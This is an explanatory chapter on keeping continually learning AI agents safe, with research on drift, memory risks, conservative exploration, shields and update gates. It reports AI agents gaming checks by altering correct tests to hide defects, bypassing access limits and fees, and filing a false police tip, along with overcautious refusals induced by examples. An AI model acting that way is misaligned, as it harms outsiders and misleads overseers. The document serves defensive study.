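Experience can also erode good working habits when it covers only part of the job. Han and colleagues, who designed the collusion game described earlier, gave language models mathematics problems that they could solve by reasoning alone or with a coding tool. The scoring deducted 0.2 points for reasoning and 0.7 for using the tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raises the expected score on a hard problem if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 5), while on an easy problem the increase must be more than about 42 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 1.2).

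The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool when appropriate, one with DPO and one with GRPO. They then put up to five easy problems and their results into the prompt and tested the models on hard problems.

| Model | Tool use, no easy problems first | Tool use, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems first | Accuracy, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
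| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The two trained versions started with the highest accuracy and lost the most. Their final scores were slightly below the untrained version's, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, on which chance typically moves a score by about four points. Tool use fell much more clearly than accuracy, which went up and down between rounds and did not follow tool use closely.

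As in the collusion game, the models learned only from the prompt, so the effect would not last unless an agent saved the history to memory. After a week of simple claims, for example, the refund agent might learn to skip looking up tracking numbers. The shop can reduce this risk by including difficult claims in each week's lessons.

### Whether learning changes goals as well as habits

The failures so far look like bad habits, such as applying a rule too widely or no longer using a tool. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning after deployment could also change an agent's goals.

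One reason is that developers lose control over how lessons generalise. Before release, they can choose training tasks carefully and remove those that reward bad behaviour. Once deployed, the agent in effect goes through another phase of training, aimed at doing well at whatever job it has. The essay compares this with how jobs can change people. Lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may become more manipulative. An agent rewarded for similar results might develop similar motives.

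Narrow training can have broad effects. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned bad character traits, such as malice or sycophancy, from examples of advice in a single field, such as health. The models then showed the same traits in other fields, while their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A shop that tested only its agent's abilities would miss this change. But the training examples were deliberately bad, so the result does not show that ordinary work has the same effect.

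The second reason is reflection. Richard Ngo, a researcher cited in the essay, uses the term "value systematisation" for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person who cares about honesty, fairness and kindness might decide that all three matter only because they increase happiness, and then accept lying whenever it makes people happier. According to the essay, an agent might do something similar because its goals conflict, it faces situations in which nobody has said what they want, it revises its picture of the world, or its developer encourages it to examine its values. A model without memory loses its conclusions when the conversation ends, but an agent that learns can save them and act on them later.

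For the refund agent, the conflict might be between pleasing customers and following the shop's rules. If it concludes after a difficult case that the rules exist only to keep customers happy, and saves that conclusion, it could start to override the rules in unrelated cases. Agents that share memory could also pass such conclusions to one another, as in the earlier discussion of learning from other systems.

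A companion essay, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, discusses two good reasons to doubt that reflection will erode an agent's earlier training. Agents may reflect only on how to reach their goals, because that is what helps them succeed, and never question the goals themselves. Even if they do question their goals, their original training may have given them motives good enough to survive the questioning. Reflection can also improve values, as when people extend moral concern to animals.

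The closest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues. When users asked an agent to put speed first during a particular chore, only 32 of the 575 resulting notes limited that priority to the chore. A judge model classified between 77 and 99 per cent of each model's notes as stating a lasting goal, and agents that received them skipped safety checks more often. This is in one sense a change of goal, but it comes from a careless sentence in a file that anyone can read and delete, and involves no reflection on values. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests a more direct test: train a model to pursue two goals in different settings, put it in a situation where they conflict, and observe what it decides and whether the decision lasts.

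An operator does not have to settle this question before acting, because the main remedies limit changes in habits and goals alike.

### A penalty for moving away from a reference version

The first remedy is to make change expensive. The operator chooses a reference version of the agent, and training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. For each situation, it is the average of log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] over the actions a that the new policy takes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows quickly if the new one often does things that the reference hardly ever did. The number β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this expression is

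π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(reward(a) / β),

so training multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose customers sometimes claim a refund for goods they bought elsewhere. The launch version pays such a claim 1 per cent of the time. Because customers like getting money, the shop's flawed reward is 1 point higher for paying than for refusing. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of paying by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises them from 1:99 to about 7.4:99, a probability of 6.9 per cent.

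If the shop resets the reference to the newest version each week, the odds grow by the same factor again.

| Weekly round | Reference reset to the newest version | Launch version kept as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 35.5% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 6.9% |

If the reference is reset after each update, each new version looks only moderately different from the last, but the penalty does not limit the total change. After n rounds, the policy is the same as if the shop had kept the launch version as the reference and divided β by n. For the same reason, tests of updates need a fixed baseline.

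A fixed reference limits good changes as well as bad ones, because the penalty applies equally to both. The agent at first asks for a tracking number in 1 per cent of disputes over lost parcels. If asking earns 1 point more than any other action, the penalty also holds that rate to 6.9 per cent, however many weeks the shop trains. To raise it to 90 per cent, the shop would have to lower β to about 0.15, which would also let improper refunds rise to 90 per cent.

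The shop can avoid much of this problem by editing the prompt. Suppose it adds an instruction to ask for tracking numbers and gives the same prompt to the reference version, which then asks 60 per cent of the time. With β still at 0.5, training raises this to 92 per cent, while improper refunds stay at 6.9 per cent. The shop could also make a thoroughly audited version the new reference. It should do this rarely, because each new reference lets the agent move further from the launch version.

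*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, gives a general formula along these lines. The formula combines current preferences with a term that ties the model to earlier aligned policies, and optionally with stored examples of past preferences. If those earlier policies include last week's, the protection can weaken in the way the table shows.

In the experiment by Yanagisawa and colleagues described earlier, such a penalty largely stopped hidden traits from passing to student models. But the researchers trained those students once, on a fixed dataset, so the experiment cannot show how well a penalty works over months of updates.

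The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation whenever a system moves too far from the tested version. An average distance could easily hide a rare but serious change. If the agent's probability of paying improper claims rose from 1 to 80 per cent, the divergence for those claims would be 3.2. But if only one claim in 1,000 is improper, they would add only 0.003 to the average. The shop should therefore measure distance separately for the kinds of claim where a mistake would be costly.

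*angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests limiting how far the agent can diverge from its launch version while writing a text. The learning agent would write until its accumulated divergence passed a threshold, and the launch version would then take over. This is meant to teach the agent to depart from the launch version only where its new knowledge matters most. It remains a proposal, and its authors are unsure whether it is the most promising one.

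### Rehearsal and repeated safety training

Another remedy is rehearsal, which mixes examples of earlier good behaviour into the new training data. If g and h are the gradients for the refund data and the safety examples, and the safety examples have weight λ, one step changes the error on them by about

−η (g · h + λ|h|²).

The second part always reduces the error. For instance, if g · h is −0.3 and |h|² is 1, any λ above 0.3 stops the safety error from rising. But this protects only the behaviour that the examples represent, so safety examples about weapons may do little to prevent improper refunds.

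Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters. After learning text skills from praised conversations, their agent followed 35.8 per cent of the outsider's instructions. In one variant, they doubled the number of conversations by adding some in which the user asked only for a reading task, the document contained no instructions and the user praised the result. The rate barely changed, at 35.0 per cent. In another, the added documents did contain instructions and the user praised the agent for not following them, which showed it where the permission ended. The rate fell to 5.8 per cent. This difference between examples may also help explain why the general safety examples in Williams and colleagues' experiment did so little against harmful replies learned from user feedback.

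The shop should therefore pair each faulty-kettle claim that the agent accepts without a photograph with a similar claim about another product, where the agent rightly asks for one. But too many examples of refusal can make an agent overcautious. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on legitimate tasks after putting 20 examples of refusals in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing none of these tasks to refusing 14.8 per cent, while Qwen3-30B still refused less than 1 per cent. The paired examples should therefore include cases where the agent ought to act.

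An operator can also repair the agent after each round of learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a company could give a model a little character training each day before redeploying it. Character training teaches a model consistent values and ways of behaving, not just which requests to refuse. The essay adds that learning after deployment could make such repairs faster, since developers could retrain an agent soon after it misbehaves in a new situation.

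After self-training had made an Absolute-Zero model less safe, Shao and colleagues tried to repair it with a short course of safety training. Its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

Repeating an incomplete repair can keep the damage within limits without removing it. Suppose each week of learning costs five points of safety, and each repair restores a fraction f of everything lost since launch. The loss that remains after each repair settles at

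5(1 − f) / f.

The agent ends up five points below its launch level if each repair restores half of what has been lost, and 20 points below if each restores a fifth. A single repair would not last long in either case, because the next week's data would push the agent in the same direction again. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly warns that defences designed for a single round of fine-tuning give only temporary protection to a system that keeps learning.

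The refund shop could avoid this accumulation by starting each round from the launch version and retraining it on all the data collected so far, much as Physical Intelligence does with its robots. Errors from one update would not carry over to the next through the weights, but the data that caused them would stay in the collection until someone removed it. Each round would also take longer as the collection grew.

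### What freezing can protect

Several of the experiments above show that freezing a model's weights does not stop learning from eroding its safety training. The coding agent whose refusals fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent had fixed weights, as did every agent in *SEABENCH*. Training a small set of added weights while freezing the rest is not enough either. Wang and colleagues used this method on three models, and the models' average rate of following the outsider's instructions rose by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points.

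Freezing makes recovery easier, because the operator can remove the added weights or text and get the original model back. But to protect behaviour while the agent is running, the frozen part must be able to overrule the part that learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes building models with stable components for safety and changeable ones for learning, but acknowledges that nobody has fully developed this approach. The refund agent already has a simpler version in the €100 limit on payments. The payment function enforces this limit whatever the agent learns, whereas a newer rule can override a sentence about the limit in the agent's instructions. The shop should therefore put its most important limits into code that the agent cannot edit.

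Code can enforce an amount, but it cannot determine whether a customer is telling the truth, so decisions like that still require rehearsal and penalties.

### Limiting what memory can influence

Memory needs its own limits because it can change an agent's behaviour without changing the weights. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how risk grows as harmless memories accumulate. They filled the memory of office assistants with up to about 4,000 routine messages from an imaginary medical practice or university. At regular points, they gave the assistant the same 40 requests and compared its answers with those of an assistant without memory. They counted a violation only if the assistant with memory behaved unsafely, the other did not, and the unsafe content came from a stored item. A typical violation might be including one patient's details in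 a reply to another patient.

Designs that searched widely through old memories reached violation rates of about 30 to 50 per cent, and the rates generally rose as memory grew. A design that used only recent messages mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. Shuffling the messages did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. Summaries also added risk by merging details from different people. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a trial run, so the rates would be lower for ordinary requests.

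Keeping only recent memories did worse than no filtering in *MemRiskBench* (2026), another set of tests for agents with memory. A recent memory can belong to the wrong customer, and an old one may contain a restriction that still applies. The refund agent should therefore search by customer and type of claim as well as by date.

The form of a memory also affects how an agent behaves. In their experiment with outdated software tests, Liang and colleagues also checked whether agents would alter a correct test to hide a security fault or similar defect. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 3.2 per cent of cases without memory, 0.8 per cent with the raw record of its earlier sessions and 82.3 per cent with its own notes. The raw record kept the reason for each repair, which the notes tended to leave out. When a lesson relaxes a check, the shop could store the original case with the note and have an employee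 confirm that the note states when the lesson applies.

Warnings in the prompt protect less well. In Shao and colleagues' customer-service and similar scenarios, an instruction to use memories only for reference reduced unsafe behaviour from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives agents misleading memories. Safety instructions there reduced unsafe answers to questions from 76.2 to 55.5 per cent in the first round, but failed when the agents did multi-step tasks.

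Strict limits also discard useful lessons. If the refund agent keeps only the past month's notes, it will have to relearn the courier's December delays every year. Before a note expires, an employee can check whether the lesson still holds and, if so, add it to the standing instructions with the conditions under which it applies.

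## Letting the system try new actions safely

The limits that protect an agent's earlier training also make it harder for the agent to find better actions. It still has to explore to discover useful ones, such as asking for a tracking number, and its failed attempts, which waste only a little computing time in a simulation, affect real people after deployment. A bad suggestion from Cursor Tab distracts a programmer for a second, but a wrong refusal leaves a customer without money the shop owes them, and a wrong movement by a warehouse robot can injure someone. Mistakes can also harm people who never chose to use the system, such as a courier whom the agent wrongly accuses of losing a parcel.

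A system that eventually performs well can still cause heavy losses while it learns. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) gives the example of a company whose recommender will eventually match its existing strategy, but could lose too many customers to poor recommendations before then. Several methods therefore limit exploration by comparing the system's performance with that of a baseline, a trusted policy such as the launch version.

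### A budget of losses

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the result of the one it picked. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a condition: at every moment, the learner must have earned at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned by then. If μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per case, the learner's budget after t cases is

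the sum of the average rewards of its chosen actions − (1 − α)μ₀t,

and this must never fall below zero.

Suppose the baseline resolves 60 per cent of refund cases and the shop will accept a loss of at most 5 per cent of those resolutions. Over 1,000 cases, the baseline would resolve 600, so the floor is 570. Each case that the baseline handles adds 0.6 − 0.57 = 0.03 to the budget. Each case given to an untested approach that always fails subtracts 0.57, so it takes 19 baseline cases to offset one trial. Even if the untested approach fails every time, it can be given 50 of the 1,000 cases, because the baseline would resolve 570 of the other 950. If it resolves some of its cases, it can be given more.

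| Success rate of the untested approach | Cases it can have out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 30% | 100 |
| 50% | 300 |
| 57% or more | All of them |

The shop does not know the success rate beforehand, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB (short for upper confidence bound), works with ranges. For each new case, it takes these steps:

1. From the results so far, compute a range that very probably contains each action's true average.
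2. Pick the action whose range has the highest upper end. This favours actions that might turn out to be very good, including those with few trials.
3. Recalculate the budget on the assumption that this action and all earlier trials are only as good as the lower ends of their ranges.
4. If the budget stays at or above zero, take the action. Otherwise, use the baseline.

The lower end is zero for an untried action, so the first trial has to wait until case 20. Suppose the new approach then resolves 40 of its first 50 cases. The simplest range that Wu and colleagues give, adapted to results that are either success or failure, now has a lower end of about 42 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Another trial can reduce the budget by at most about 0.15, so five baseline cases are enough to make up for it, instead of 19. The algorithm also revalues the 50 earlier trials at this lower end, which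 frees enough budget for more than 100 new ones.

The shop could instead use only the baseline until it had built up a large budget, then explore freely. Wu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, this approach multiplies the learner's total shortfall against the best action, while Conservative UCB only adds to it.

The guarantee applies to average success rates, so the actual count can still fall below the floor. Over 1,000 cases, the number resolved typically varies by about 15 through chance. If all 50 trials fail, the shop has roughly an even chance of resolving fewer than 570 cases. To be 95 per cent sure of resolving at least 570, it could run only about seven trials that always fail. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) treats conservative exploration as especially useful in fields such as health care and investment, which cannot tolerate larger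 losses than the baseline's.

Conservative UCB also assumes that average success rates stay the same and that each result arrives before the next decision. The basic version needs to know the baseline's success rate, although Wu and colleagues show how to estimate it. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to cases that differ from one another, such as a cracked kettle and a lost parcel, but assumes that the expected reward is a linear function of a case's features.

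Even when all this holds, the budget does not control which customers bear the losses. All 50 failed trials could fall on customers who write poor English without changing the total. The shop should choose cases for trials at random and set a separate floor for each group it can identify.

### Changing only what the data support

A weekly update suits a different method, safe policy improvement, which learns from a batch of past cases instead of deciding case by case. Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes proposed a simple version in 2019:

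1. Record the situations the baseline meets, the actions it takes and the results.
2. Count how often the baseline took each action in each kind of situation.
3. Where the count is below a threshold, keep the baseline's probability for that action unchanged.
4. Give the remaining probability to the action with the best estimated result among those above the threshold.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 claims for cracked goods and a threshold of 100.

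| Action | Times taken | Resolved | Probability in launch version | Probability in new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 700 | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Ask for a photograph | 280 | 68% | 28% | 98% |
| Offer a replacement | 20 | 85% | 2% | 2% |

The estimated share of resolved claims rises from 63 to 68 per cent. Offering a replacement has the best record, but 17 successes in 20 attempts could easily be luck, so the method keeps the probability of offering one at 2 per cent. After five batches of this size, the number of attempts reaches 100 and the method can start to favour replacements. If the launch version had never offered a replacement, that number would stay at zero. The method therefore makes safe use of the exploration the launch version already does, but does not add any.

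One method lets the agent change its behavior a great deal where evidence is plentiful, but not at all where evidence falls below a threshold. This is more selective than a penalty for moving away from the launch version. With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the launch version, and raising the threshold reduces the possible loss.

That guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the recorded ones and the shop sorts conversations into kinds of situation that capture whatever influenced the baseline's choices. If the launch version asked for photographs mainly when a claim was easy to check, the 68 per cent reflects easier claims, and asking everyone would give a worse result. This sorting is the weakest part of the method for a language agent, because it never receives exactly the same conversation twice.

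### Blocking actions that break a rule

Budgets and thresholds allow some failures, so they are unsuitable where even one failure is unacceptable. In those cases, an operator can use a shield, a program that checks every action against a formal rule before the system carries it out. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method for reinforcement learning in 2018. Behdin and colleagues cite it among the research that they believe shows adaptation and safety are compatible.

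Building a shield requires a precise rule about what must never happen and a model of what each action can lead to. A program then finds every situation from which the system can follow the rule indefinitely, whatever its surroundings do. While the system runs, the shield blocks any action that could take it outside those situations.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 3 metres per second and is 5 metres from a walkway it must not enter. Each second, it can speed up by 1 metre per second, hold its speed or slow down by 1, and then travels at the new speed. If it holds its speed, it will be 2 metres from the walkway after one second. Even if it brakes from then on, it will travel 2 metres, then 1 more, and end up in the walkway. The shield therefore blocks holding and speeding up. If the robot slows down immediately, it travels 2 metres, then 1, and stops 2 metres from the walkway. With a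 penalty for entering the walkway instead of a shield, the robot would learn this only after going in, perhaps many times.

The proof holds only if the model is accurate. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the robot enters the walkway even when it brakes at once (2.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 6 metres). The rule can also be wrong. The refund agent's payment limit is a simple shield, but a rule against payments above €100 would not stop three payments of €100 for one €90 kettle. A better rule would cap the total paid on each order at the order's price, which requires the shield to track earlier payments.

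Shields also complicate learning. If the agent proposes one action and the shield replaces it with another, the training data must record the replacement. Otherwise, the agent may learn that the blocked action worked.

Operators can write similar rules for language agents using AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun presented in 2025. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking its user. AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe runs by coding agents, and simulated self-driving cars complied with its rules every time. These are good results, but they cover only harms that somebody had anticipated and written rules for.

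### Asking or handing over when unsure

An agent can also leave a decision to a person when it is unsure. The difficulty is deciding how unsure it has to be. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets that limit from past cases:

1. Take several hundred cases in which auditors have established the right action, and note the probability that the agent gave to that action in each.
2. Find the threshold that 95 per cent of these probabilities reach.
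3. In a new case, list every action whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If the list contains exactly one action, take it. Otherwise, ask a question or hand the case to an employee.

In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues applied this to robots, including physical ones, that plan with language models. For example, if someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one, both may be on the robot's list, so it asks which one to use.

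If new cases come from the same mix as the audited ones, the right action will be on the list about 95 per cent of the time, so the agent will act wrongly on its own in at most about 50 of 1,000 cases. But if it handles only 400 of those cases alone and hands over the rest, the error rate among its own decisions could be as high as about one in eight. The shop should measure that rate separately.

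Each weekly update changes the agent's probabilities, so the shop has to set the threshold again with newly audited cases. The guarantee also fails for a new type of fraud, because the agent may be confident and wrong. Behdin and colleagues mention research in which agents learned to act cautiously when they observed something unfamiliar. This caution would help if the new fraud looked unfamiliar to the agent.

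An agent can hand over only as many cases as employees have time to handle. At five minutes each, 300 cases a week would take 25 hours. When an agent hands over a case, the employee also decides what to do, so the agent doesn't explore. The agent can learn from what the employee does, as robots learn when a person takes over, but it will not discover an approach that no employee uses.

### Trials on robots and in live services

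In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause let a small four-rotor drone tune its own flight controller. Their method started with settings that were safe but performed poorly. It used data from each flight to predict how similar settings would perform, and tried only those whose predicted performance stayed above a safety limit even on a pessimistic estimate. The controller improved without human intervention. The method relies on the assumption that similar settings have similar effects. This is reasonable for a flight controller but not for a language agent, because adding "not" to a reply can reverse its meaning.

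Recent robots have learned harder tasks with less formal protection. The systems of Luo and colleagues (2024) and Amin and colleagues (2025), described earlier, learned with people ready to take over. Their success shows that robots can practice on real machines under supervision, but not how safely they would explore alone in a crowded building.

Training in simulation first can greatly reduce the number of real attempts a system needs to learn a task. Behdin and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects with 5,000 real samples instead of 580,000. If one grasp in 1,000 damaged something, the robot would cause about five accidents instead of 580.

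Live services have tried new actions mainly where mistakes do little harm or are easy to stop. Programmers can ignore a random suggestion from Cursor Tab, and Lyft could switch off its new matching program for a whole region. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft's engineers still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Language agents that can fill in forms and run commands are harder to contain, because their actions can affect people who have no connection with the service.

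### When a test reached the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

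The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police replied that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that models filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It described most of the behaviour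 as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

The instructions for the July test are an example of an incomplete rule. They told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. A shield that enforced the same list could have let the tip through. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because it would have blocked any action that nobody had thought to include. For instance, Anthropic could have let Claude read any page but submit forms only on websites the company had built for the test.

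These incidents happened during evaluations and internal use, not while an agent was exploring to learn after deployment. But an agent that explores on live websites could reach outsiders in the same way. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not state how many incidents it found or how many test records it searched, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. Anthropic was still searching other records, including those from reinforcement-learning environments with internet access.

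In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It said its new tools blocked every case in the report, but it already knew about those cases, so this is weaker evidence that the tools would catch new ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such safeguard, a trained classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can miss attempts, however, and unlike a shield it offers no proof of safety.

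### Delayed, rare and irreversible harm

A loss budget works only if the shop learns about losses in time. If the refund agent tries promising refunds before it has confirmed the payment, the shop may record those cases as resolved and hear about the missing money only two weeks later. By then, the budget rule may have allowed the agent to use the new approach in most of the shop's cases, up to 2,000. The shop can prevent this by counting each trial as a failure until the time for complaints has passed. The agent then explores more slowly, but the budget covers losses the shop has not yet seen.

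Some actions also leave the system in a worse position for later decisions. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, when actions come in sequences, going back to the baseline may not immediately refill the budget. A baseline that handles ordinary complaints well may do badly with a customer an experiment has already angered. The paper adds that no learning algorithm can guarantee that it will never do worse than the baseline, so the operator has to accept some loss or stop exploring.

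Rare disasters are hard to detect in small trials. If 50 trials pass without one, an operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 6 per cent. Behdin and colleagues warn that an agent may treat a rare but very costly event as impossible. They also note that long-run averages can mislead when a system can reach a state it cannot recover from, such as a permanent shutdown.

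Before any trials begin, the shop should sort the agent's actions by how easily someone can undo them. Asking for a tracking number takes the customer a minute, so the agent can try it freely. Offering a replacement costs money, so the agent can try it within the loss budget. Reporting a customer to the police for fraud could harm an innocent person in ways that no later correction would fully repair. The agent should not experiment with that action, and the reporting tool should require an employee's approval every time.

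## Testing each update before it goes live

Even when the refund agent explores carefully, each week's learning produces a version that has never dealt with a customer. The acceptance gate, which this version must pass before release, is the shop's last chance to stop a bad lesson from affecting every customer.

### From hidden tests to release

The shop can test an update in four stages:

1. The current version and the update handle the same past claims, for which auditors have already established the right decision. Copies of the payment and order tools stand in for the real ones, so no money moves. The shop hides these claims from the agent and from whoever writes the updates.
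2. The shop breaks the results down by category, such as lost parcels, cracked goods and improper claims, and checks that no category has become much worse.
3. The update serves a random 5 per cent of customers for a week while auditors check its decisions.
4. The update goes to everyone, and the shop stores the previous version in case it has to go back.

Some checks in the second stage work even when nobody knows the right answer. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes metamorphic tests, which check the relation between two outputs. For example, the shop could submit the same claim under two customer names and require the same decision.

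The hidden tests come first because a small trial has too few claims to measure accuracy well. In one week, 5 per cent of customers make about 50 claims, of which 15 are invalid. If the agent went from refusing 95 per cent of invalid claims to refusing 85 per cent, the expected number of wrong payments would rise from 0.75 to 2.25, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A trial is better for finding problems that can't be found in past claims, such as customers misunderstanding a new question. Auditors have to be involved because users may like a bad update, as they did with the GPT-4o update described earlier.

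*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that applied both kinds of test to rules that agents write for themselves. Where possible, the gate replayed up to three earlier failures and two earlier successes with the new rule in force. Replay was impossible on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, so the gate checked only whether the failure became rarer over the next three sessions. It rejected no rules there, compared with 46 per cent across all the benchmarks combined.

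### Why a better average is not enough

Many systems accept any update that raises the average score on a test set. But an update that makes no real difference has about an even chance of scoring higher. Picking the best of several updates makes this problem worse. If chance typically moves a score by 3 points and developers test ten useless updates, the best will appear to gain about 4.6 points on average.

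In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt for solving six kinds of mathematical puzzle. They started from a prompt that already worked well and accepted any rewrite with a higher average score on 50 new puzzles of each kind. Of the 120 rewrites accepted over ten runs, 54 brought no gain on a much larger test. In seven of the runs, the true average fell at some point by more than 2 percentage points.

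Reusing the same test items causes a different error, since some updates pass because they happen to suit those items. When Hamm and Zhang used one set of ten puzzles per kind for 100 decisions, the measured gain exceeded the real one by 6.8 points if the model writing the prompts had access to puzzles from the set. Hiding the set reduced the excess only to 4.6 points, because the gate was still choosing among many prompts using the same few puzzles. With 40 puzzles per kind, the excess was about 1 point whether or not the set was hidden, and could have been due to chance.

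An average can also rise while the agent loses abilities it had. For example, an update that fixes 41 claims and breaks 40 others raises the average. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the average-score rule on agents that edit their own skill documents, using four models and five benchmarks. Accepted edits broke between 2.4 and 45.6 per cent of the items that the agents could already solve. Tayebati and colleagues found the same conflict in rejected updates. Their gate rejected 383 rules after replay, and 211 of these had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that worked before. Each replay included at most two protected cases, so it probably missed other damage.

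### The acceptance rule in TAME

Hamm and Zhang describe a family of acceptance rules with four settings: tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data. Let s(c) be the share of test items in category c that a version gets right. The gate accepts an update only if

the average over categories of [s_new(c) − s_current(c)] ≥ τ, and

s_new(c) ≥ a(c) − η for every category c.

The margin τ is the smallest average gain that counts as an improvement. The tolerance η is the largest drop the gate allows in any category, measured from an anchor a(c). The anchor can be the current version's score, the launch version's score, or the best score of any accepted version. The gate can use new evaluation items for each decision or reuse the same set.

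If the margin is larger than the possible error in the measured gain, every accepted update raises the average. If the anchor is the launch version, no category falls more than η + 2ε below its launch level, where ε is the largest error in any category score. The error counts twice because the test may have scored the launch version too low and the update too high. If the anchor is the best score, the same limit applies relative to the best level reached so far. These limits hold with high probability for every version in use during the run, regardless of how the updates were produced.

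The proofs assume that the shop finalises an update before drawing the claims that test it, draws those claims independently, and scores them consistently and accurately. If auditors' scores misstate the true rate in a category by up to 1 point, the possible loss grows by 2 points.

### Fifteen updates that all pass

The choice of anchor can determine whether a long series of improvements ends well. Suppose the shop's hidden tests have two categories, and the launch version resolves 35 per cent of disputes and refuses 95 per cent of improper refunds. Each update raises the first score by 4 points and lowers the second by 2, so the average rises by 1 point. The margin is no more than 1 point and the tolerance is 2 points.

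| Version | Disputes resolved | Improper refunds refused | Average | Compared with current version | Compared with launch version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 35% | 95% | 65% | | |
| Update 1 | 39% | 93% | 66% | Passes | Passes |
| Update 2 | 43% | 91% | 67% | Passes | Fails |
| Update 5 | 55% | 85% | 70% | Passes | Fails |
| Update 10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | Passes | Fails |
| Update 15 | 95% | 65% | 80% | Passes | Fails |

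A gate that compares each update with the current version accepts all 15, and the agent ends up paying 35 per cent of improper claims instead of 5 per cent. A gate that compares each update with the launch version accepts the first and rejects the second. The agent then continues to resolve 39 per cent of disputes and refuse 93 per cent of improper claims until someone finds an update that helps with disputes without weakening refusals further. If the shop is willing to accept weaker refusals to resolve more disputes, it should set a wider tolerance beforehand instead of letting refusals weaken unnoticed.

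Anchoring to the best score gives the same result here, but it also protects later gains. Suppose a future version resolves 80 per cent of disputes and refuses 93 per cent of improper refunds, and an update would change these figures to 74 and 100 per cent. The average would rise by half a point. If that meets the margin, the update passes under the launch anchor, because 74 is far above the launch score of 35, but fails under the best-score anchor, because it loses 6 points on disputes.

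*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on a similar problem in medical software. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon (2021) studied "bio-creep", in which a product deteriorates because each new version can be slightly worse than an approved one. A training penalty weakens in a similar way if its reference version changes every week.

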